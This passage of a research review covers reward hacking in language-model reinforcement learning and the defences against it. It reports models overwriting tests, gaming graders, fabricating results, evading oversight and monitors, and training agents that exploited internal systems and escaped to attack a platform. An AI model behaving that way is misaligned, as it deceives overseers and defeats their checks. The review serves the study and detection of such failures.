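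Anthropic has found signs of such reasoning inside its own models. Højmark and colleagues cite its reports that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. With Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Some of the reward may therefore have depended on modelling the grader, although interfering with a network's activity can also impair its performance in other ways.

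### Effects beyond the hacked task

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic examined how learning to exploit coding environments during reinforcement learning affected a model's other behaviour. According to Rogero, deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research became far more common after the model learned to hack. Further training on human preferences removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. Thaman is more cautious, reporting that the wider effects appeared in some evaluations.

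*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports further evidence from fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on examples of hacking that did little harm. The model's rate of successful hacking on tasks where hacking caused serious harm rose from 28 to 78 per cent. After training only on tasks without oversight, its rate of hacking that required evading oversight rose from 23 to 50 per cent. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, so the model may not have had to generalise very far.

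The most serious incident occurred at OpenAI. By Rogero's account, models in training exploited an internal software-management system for more than two months, first to exchange messages and later with administrator rights. OpenAI noticed in early July 2026, when the system crashed, then closed the loopholes and continued training. Days later, agents escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August 2026, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their evaluation was scored. Rogero argues that training had reinforced their search for exploits. That is plausible, since successful exploits raise the reward, but the size of the effect is unknown because there was no comparison run without the exploits.

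### Results checked outside training

Ordinary benchmark scores also keep rising. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, which rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. But flaws in the benchmarks can carry over to the index. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified eight recurring kinds of flaw from past incidents and built BenchJack, a system that uses coding agents to search popular benchmarks for them. Better evidence of reasoning comes from results that someone can check without relying on a benchmark's tests.

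Mathematics provides the clearest cases. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports further checks, which confirmed both the original and a 76,000-line version posted five days later.

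Readers can accept a Lean proof without trusting the model or reading its argument, because Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step. Lean's website describes a project, Tau Ceti, in which people set the direction, AI writes and reviews the code, and the kernel checks the proofs. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem, but this is manageable for a famous conjecture with a short statement.

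In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether certain logical formulas can be true, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI published a machine-checked proof in Lean that a faster method exists. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic also published a refutation by its own model, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI had already announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, also formulated fully in Lean, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports.

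Memorisation cannot explain these results, since nobody knew the answers. A flawed grader is also an unlikely explanation, because a false proof that it accepted would still have had to pass the independent checks. Even if developers had used Lean to reward the models during training, Lean's verdict on a correctly stated theorem is as close to the true reward as any automatic check can get.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in an October 2025 paper of the same name, tests AI agents on more ordinary work, using real freelance projects that clients had paid for. Evaluators decide whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. At the time, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and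 about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators can overrate polished work, so this check is less exact than Lean's, but polish alone is unlikely to explain an increase of that size.

Models with strong results of this kind can still misbehave. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that GPT-6 Astra matched human performance on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that OpenAI does not run. In the same launch material, OpenAI concedes that the model sometimes tries to evade human oversight. A sound result shows that a model can reason well enough to produce it, but is little evidence of how the model behaves when a shortcut is available.

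### What stands between these results and reinforcement learning

Crediting such achievements to reinforcement learning requires knowing what the same models could do without it. Several other things changed at the same time, starting with pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI reported how well its base models predict its own code. METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), calculated from these data that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The measurements come from base models, so reinforcement learning of those models cannot explain the improvement. The acceleration began in the same year that the Riemann and 3-SAT results appeared. A better base model also gives reinforcement learning more successes on hard problems to learn from, so the two contributions may multiply rather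 than add.

Models also use more computation per answer. In *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview published by The Transcript Desk, the OpenAI researcher links more computation to slower answers that are more likely to be correct. In Jain's audit, Claude Opus 4.8 with restricted access scored 74.4 per cent on SWE-bench Multilingual at its lowest effort setting and 82.0 per cent at its highest. This 7.7-point gain, with the same parameters, is larger than the 6.0 points gained between versions 4.6 and 4.8 at maximum effort. The gap between open and restricted access also grew with effort, from 5.2 to 9.1 points, so extra effort brought both more honest solutions and more retrieved ones.

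GPT-5.6 Sol shows a similar effect. R&D World reports that it scored 88.8 on the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench and 91.9 in a mode that divides the work among several agents, compared with 88.0 for its predecessor. OpenAI acknowledges that the model sometimes cheats and fabricates research results, so higher scores may partly reflect cheating. Extra computation and reinforcement learning partly overlap as explanations, because the ability to use a long chain of reasoning can itself come from reinforcement learning, as with the Qwen Team's agent, which learned to take more steps.

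The amount of computation matters even more for proofs, because a checker can pick out the one attempt that works. If a model finds a valid proof once in 100,000 attempts, a million attempts will almost certainly produce one (the probability is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or over 99.99 per cent). So a published proof is evidence about pass@k for an unknown and possibly very large k. It cannot show whether training raised the chance of success per attempt, and nobody has published how often the base models would succeed with the same amount of search.

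Human guidance also played a part in some cases. Alpöge describes steering the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). An expert who points a model towards a promising route supplies some of the reasoning, and the finished proof does not show how much. Anthropic states, however, that its model found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm without human input.

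The largest obstacle is that developers keep their training secret. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the base models behind their strongest systems, so outsiders cannot compare the models before and after training, as they can with Qwen or Llama. The o3 checkpoints were an exception, but Højmark and colleagues used them to measure reward-seeking, not reasoning. This secrecy also weakens claims about cheating, because outsiders cannot tell whether the difference between o3's high exploit rate and Claude Opus 4.5's low one comes from the amount of reinforcement learning, the quality of the verifiers or later training against cheating.

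## Detecting and preventing over-optimisation during a training run

Unlike outsiders, the developer of a frontier model has every checkpoint and can score each one in several ways. The developer can therefore notice over-optimisation as it happens, if there is another score to compare with the training reward.

### A second score on the policy's own responses

The most direct check is to sample the policy's current responses and mark them with something more reliable than the training verifier, such as experts or a stricter set of tests. Methods that are too slow for millions of responses are practical for a few hundred. Suppose experts mark 200 responses that the verifier accepted early in a run and find 10 per cent of them wrong, with a margin of error of about 4 points. If 20 per cent of a later sample is wrong, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

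The sample must come from the current policy, because a verifier's error rates depend on the responses it grades. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which a verifier without reference answers correctly rejected 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a strong model's. The measurement did not involve reinforcement learning, so they only hypothesise that verifiers with an answer key deteriorate in the same way.

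They also propose a reporting protocol for training studies. These are its main items:

| What to report | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| False positive and false negative rates on the policy's own responses, at the start and end | A verifier that gets worse as the policy changes |
| A trusted reward alongside the training reward | The point where the two diverge |
| The final checkpoint as well as the best one | A late collapse |
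| Control runs with random rewards and format-only rewards | Gains that did not depend on correct rewards |
| Problems newer than the model, and a test for contamination | Memorised answers |
| More than one model family | Effects peculiar to one family |
| Results for each problem and category, and pass@k as well as pass@1 | Losses that an average hides |
| Several random seeds | A lucky or unlucky run |

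The protocol also covers the verifier's exact settings and the program that grades the final evaluation, since a different way of extracting answers can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points. Breakdowns of the results matter too, because in one study of audio tasks, about two-thirds of the gain came from a single question template. Each item responds to a problem in earlier work, but Gupta and Joshi did not test the protocol as a whole. One item, a control run with random rewards, takes about as much computing power as the run it is meant to check.

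### How early the policy could have answered

Training software already records response length, KL divergence and entropy, but none of them reliably indicates over-optimisation. Gupta and Joshi advise against treating entropy as a sign that training is going well. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) found in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* that length and KL divergence changed in much the same way whether or not a policy was hacking the reward.

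Wang and colleagues propose a method, TRACE, that measures how much of its written reasoning the policy needs to earn the reward. Like Yu and colleagues, they cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once, but they record the average proxy reward at each cut. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. If a policy copies a leaked answer and earns 0.9 at every cut, it scores 0.9. If an honest policy earns 0.1 until it has written 80 per cent of its reasoning and 1 after that, it scores 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. They flag responses that score higher than the policy's average before training.

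TRACE was tested on small models trained with planted loopholes. In one mathematics setting, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer, and the policy learned to work through a problem normally and then put a minus sign before the answer.

Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with a larger language model that read the full reasoning. They used F1, a measure that combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct (1 is perfect). With leaked answers in mathematics, TRACE came close to 1, while the larger model levelled off at about 0.7. With leaked solutions in programming, TRACE scored 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1. TRACE can also help to find an unknown loophole. When they sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model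 to compare them, the model identified the ID numbers as the cause.

But a model can also reach an answer early without hacking. Yu and colleagues' models solved some small puzzles legitimately without needing the steps they wrote, and TRACE would probably give such models high scores too. Unnecessarily long reasoning on easy problems also produces high scores. TRACE cannot be used on a policy that writes no reasoning, such as one of Wang and colleagues' own programming models. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high scores in training would teach the policy to hide its shortcut until the end of the reasoning, so TRACE is better suited to monitoring than to use as a reward.

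### Warnings before hacking begins

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for a signal that appears before the policy starts hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems whose tests could be passed in three illegitimate ways, such as returning an object that counts as equal to any value. During training, they repeatedly showed the policy the same set of known hacks and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it worked. Two language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The warning score, PRIME, is the share of hacks for which all three replies got at least 4.

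The policy learned to judge correctness at about step 27, to predict the test results at about step 47, and to explain the exploits at about step 103. The warning score passed 0.35 near step 124, and sustained hacking, defined as hacking in at least 25 per cent of responses, began near step 164. The score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate could predict. Checkpoints with a high score but a hacking rate below 5 per cent reached a rate of 37 per cent 20 steps later, compared with 25 per cent for checkpoints that had a low score but already hacked in 15 to 30 per cent of responses.

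The 40 steps of warning are less useful than they sound. The share of programs that passed the complete tests peaked near step 100, so a trusted second score would have started to fall before PRIME reached its threshold. The method also needs examples of hacks to show the policy, and a developer who has them already knows of the loophole and could try to close it.

Beigi and colleagues also changed the reward for a policy that had already begun to hack. When they blocked two of the three exploits, the policy switched to the one left open, which then appeared in 49 to 61 per cent of responses, depending on which exploit it was. When they used the complete tests as the reward instead, hacking fell from 40 to 3 per cent, but the warning score stayed at about 0.73. After they restored the faulty tests, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A low hacking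 rate after a repair therefore doesn't mean that the policy has lost the ability to hack.

### Hacking that recedes and returns

Hacking can also recede without any repair. In the earlier example of models that overwrote their tests, Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on LeetCode programming problems (*From Rebound to Remedy*, 2026). The models' first attempts to overwrite the tests failed because the new tests still checked the program, which was wrong. The models mostly attempted honest solutions between about steps 10 and 25, then went back to overwriting the tests, this time with code that printed results without checking them. This happened with all five random seeds for both models, so a developer who looked only at step 20 would have been wrongly reassured.

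Wu and Tang then varied the supply of honest reward. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, did. When they limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, both models returned to hacking sooner. These results are more direct evidence that a shortage of honest reward encourages hacking than the earlier comparisons between training runs were.

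Their remedy uses the model's internal activity. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, unrelated to programming, that differed in whether the speaker took a shortcut. The average difference in the model's activity between the two sentences in 60 of these pairs gave a "shortcut" direction, and each response received a score for how strongly its activity pointed that way. If a response scored z standard deviations above its group's average, they changed its reward r to

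r′ = r · (1 − α · S(z))

where S(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and α sets the strength of the penalty. Responses at or below the average kept their reward.

A successful hack earned a reward of 3.5, and an honest program that ran but failed the tests earned 0.5. For a hack with z = 1, S(z) is 0.73, so the hack earns 0.94 with α = 1, which is more than the honest failure, and −1.6 with α = 2. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell from 84.0 to 24.9 per cent when α was raised from 1 to 2.

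| Condition during training | Phi-4-mini: hacking | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacking | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writable tests, no defence | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction suppressed while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty from the shortcut score, α = 2 | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
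| Protected tests, no defence | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Wu and Tang measured hacking with writable tests and problem-solving with protected ones. The shortcut penalty worked best of the three defences, but Phi-4-mini still hacked in a quarter of its responses. The judge prevented nearly as much hacking without access to the model's internal activity. With protected tests, the shortcut penalty lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by only 0.2 points. Protecting the tests worked better than any of the defences, and Wu and Tang acknowledge that it is also simpler. They used this loophole because it makes hacking easy to identify. The penalty would be more useful where the loophole is unknown.

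### Penalising or discarding suspect responses

*Steering RL Training* (2025) compares defences against almost the same loophole when training Qwen3-4B. Without a defence, the policy discovered the loophole within 80 to 100 steps in every run and ended up hacking in 79 per cent of responses. The team then added a monitor that flagged suspected hacks. In some runs they penalised flagged responses by an amount equal to the reward for a correct solution, and in others they excluded flagged responses from the update.

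With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced hacking to almost zero and screening reduced it to 0.9 per cent. The policies trained with these methods also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, and the team could not explain why. Screening left some hacking because it did not discourage related behaviour. The policy could still earn reward for a correct solution that also overwrote the tests, and it kept producing such solutions.

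Penalties also prevented hacking more reliably than screening when the monitor was imperfect. One monitor, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity), was right about only 80 per cent of responses during training. Even so, none of the three runs that used it for a penalty ended in hacking, compared with one of the three that used it for screening. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, the penalty still protected against hacking, but two of three screening runs ended in hacking. The judge also raised many false alarms, and using it for either a penalty or screening clearly reduced how much programming the policy learned. Across all the runs, less accurate monitors were associated with worse programming but not reliably with more hacking.

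The size of the penalty matters when the monitor misses some hacks. If R is the reward for passing the tests, P is the penalty, and the monitor catches a share q of hacks, a hack earns on average

R − q · P

more than an honest failure. With P = R and q = 0.9, that is still 0.1R, so hacking remains slightly profitable compared with failing. The penalty has to exceed R/q, or 1.11R here, to remove the advantage. But a larger penalty also makes each false alarm more costly to an honest solution. The team saw one run fail because its penalty was too small, and others fail because screening discarded so many responses that the few missed hacks dominated the updates.

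A policy can also learn to evade its monitor. In runs that ended in hacking, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to end, while in the other runs it changed little. In one run the responses grew much longer, and the judge was known to be less accurate on long responses. The team considers this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive because few runs ended in hacking.

They also tried inoculation prompting, in which the developer requests hacking in the training prompt and removes the request afterwards, so that the policy should associate hacking with the request. The prompt that prevented the most hacking also reduced programming ability the most. Each condition had only three runs, and the results varied greatly between them, often ending with either no hacking or a rate of 40 to 60 per cent, so a single run would have been misleading.

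### Correcting for known error rates

Monitors aim to catch exploitable false positives. If a verifier's errors are random and their rates are known, developers can correct the training signal instead. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe two corrections. The backward correction recovers the correct reward on average. In its simplest form it is

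corrected reward = (observed reward − false positive rate) / J

where J is again 1 minus both error rates. With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.3, J is 0.6, so an accepted response counts as 1.5 and a rejected one as −0.17. A right response then earns 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0. When J is small, the division magnifies chance variation. Developers also have to apply the correction after GRPO has rescaled the rewards within each group, since the rescaling would otherwise cancel it.

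The forward correction reweights the update and needs only the false negative rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, developers can estimate this rate during training by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers. When the planted false negatives depended on the answer's format, the trained model scored 31.2 per cent with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the corrections improved on a rule-based reward by only 1.2 to 2.8 points. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) estimated the error rates of existing reward models, applied a similar method to them, and gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

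These methods assume that the error rates do not depend on what the response contains. They increase the reward for every accepted response by the same rule, whether it is an exploit or a correct solution. Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys also violate the assumption, which is probably why such corrections did not help with those keys.

Hybrid verifiers, such as TinyV and the one Huang and colleagues built, do not need an estimate of the error rate. Gupta and Joshi report that Huang and colleagues' verifier added 25.7 per cent to training time, about four times as much as TinyV did. Neither verifier removes false positives made by the rules, and the model that rechecks answers can add its own.

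Developers can also train a judge to resist known exploits. Gupta and Joshi describe one experiment in which fine-tuning a judge on short texts that had fooled it cut the average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. But a new search found other texts that fooled the fine-tuned judges between 8.75 and 31 per cent of the time.

### Closing the loopholes

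The alternative is to remove the flaw from the task or the tests, which can be cheap. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated procedure fixed 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60, and that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests in Zhang's MBPP exercises would remove about half of the undeserved reward. Such repairs close only the loopholes that someone has found. The same is true of Helff and colleagues' renamed trains and Khalifa and colleagues' filtering of cheating examples.

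*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a defence that the team updates during training. The tasks resemble those in the team's earlier work, where an agent learned to download the fixes. A monitor checks the record of each attempt, including commands and network access, and the team penalises actions such as looking up the original fix. Periodically, a reviewing agent reads new attempts, especially those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and the team adds recurring shortcuts to the list of behaviours the monitor looks for.

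| Average over three SWE-bench tests | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed after triggering the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The unmonitored policy looks 7.7 points better on pass rate alone, but its rate of clean passes was 20 points lower. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of monitoring, because the same monitor supplied the penalty and decided which passes were clean, so a policy that had learned to evade it would also look clean. Some flagged attempts might also have succeeded without the shortcut.

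The team also filtered its training tasks with a judge that checked whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Tasks that the policy never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so a task with no successes may be faulty rather than hard. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of the three SWE-bench tests and left the third about the same.

### Why one reward may not be enough

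The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward can guide a coding agent indefinitely. A reward has to be practical to use at scale, reflect what the user wants, and withstand optimisation, and the team says most existing rewards meet only two of these requirements. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly robust, but they cover only part of what users want. Language-model judges cover more but are easier to exploit. Expert reviewers are reliable but too slow.

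The team's work on web pages supports the point about judges. When a judge saw only the code and screenshots, the policy wrote longer and longer code to raise its score. Using a judge that operated the page in a browser avoided this and led to better test results. However, more detailed rules do not always improve a judge. For a judge of whole software projects, adding rules helped at first, but the most detailed version picked the best of several projects 59.6 per cent of the time, compared with 67.4 per cent for the version before it.

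These results support using several checks and updating them, but they do not prove that every fixed reward eventually fails. The team tested different rewards on different kinds of task, and did not show that the browser-based judge, for example, would fail with a stronger policy. A proof checker is the most plausible exception, but it can be given faulty statements to prove. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, including statements that were trivial or impossible to prove.

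### Few tests of defences in training

The evidence for all these defences is limited. Gupta and Joshi's survey found only seven studies, including Wu and Tang's, that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each covered one task or a few models. *Steering RL Training* and *The Verification Horizon*, which are not among the seven, are also narrow, as both used Qwen models on programming tasks. No defence in the survey has been shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

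Limiting the KL divergence or using a perfect verifier on some steps can delay the damage, but neither removes the exploit. A defence that worked in one run also needs rechecking as the policy improves, most directly by independently marking a fresh sample of the policy's responses.
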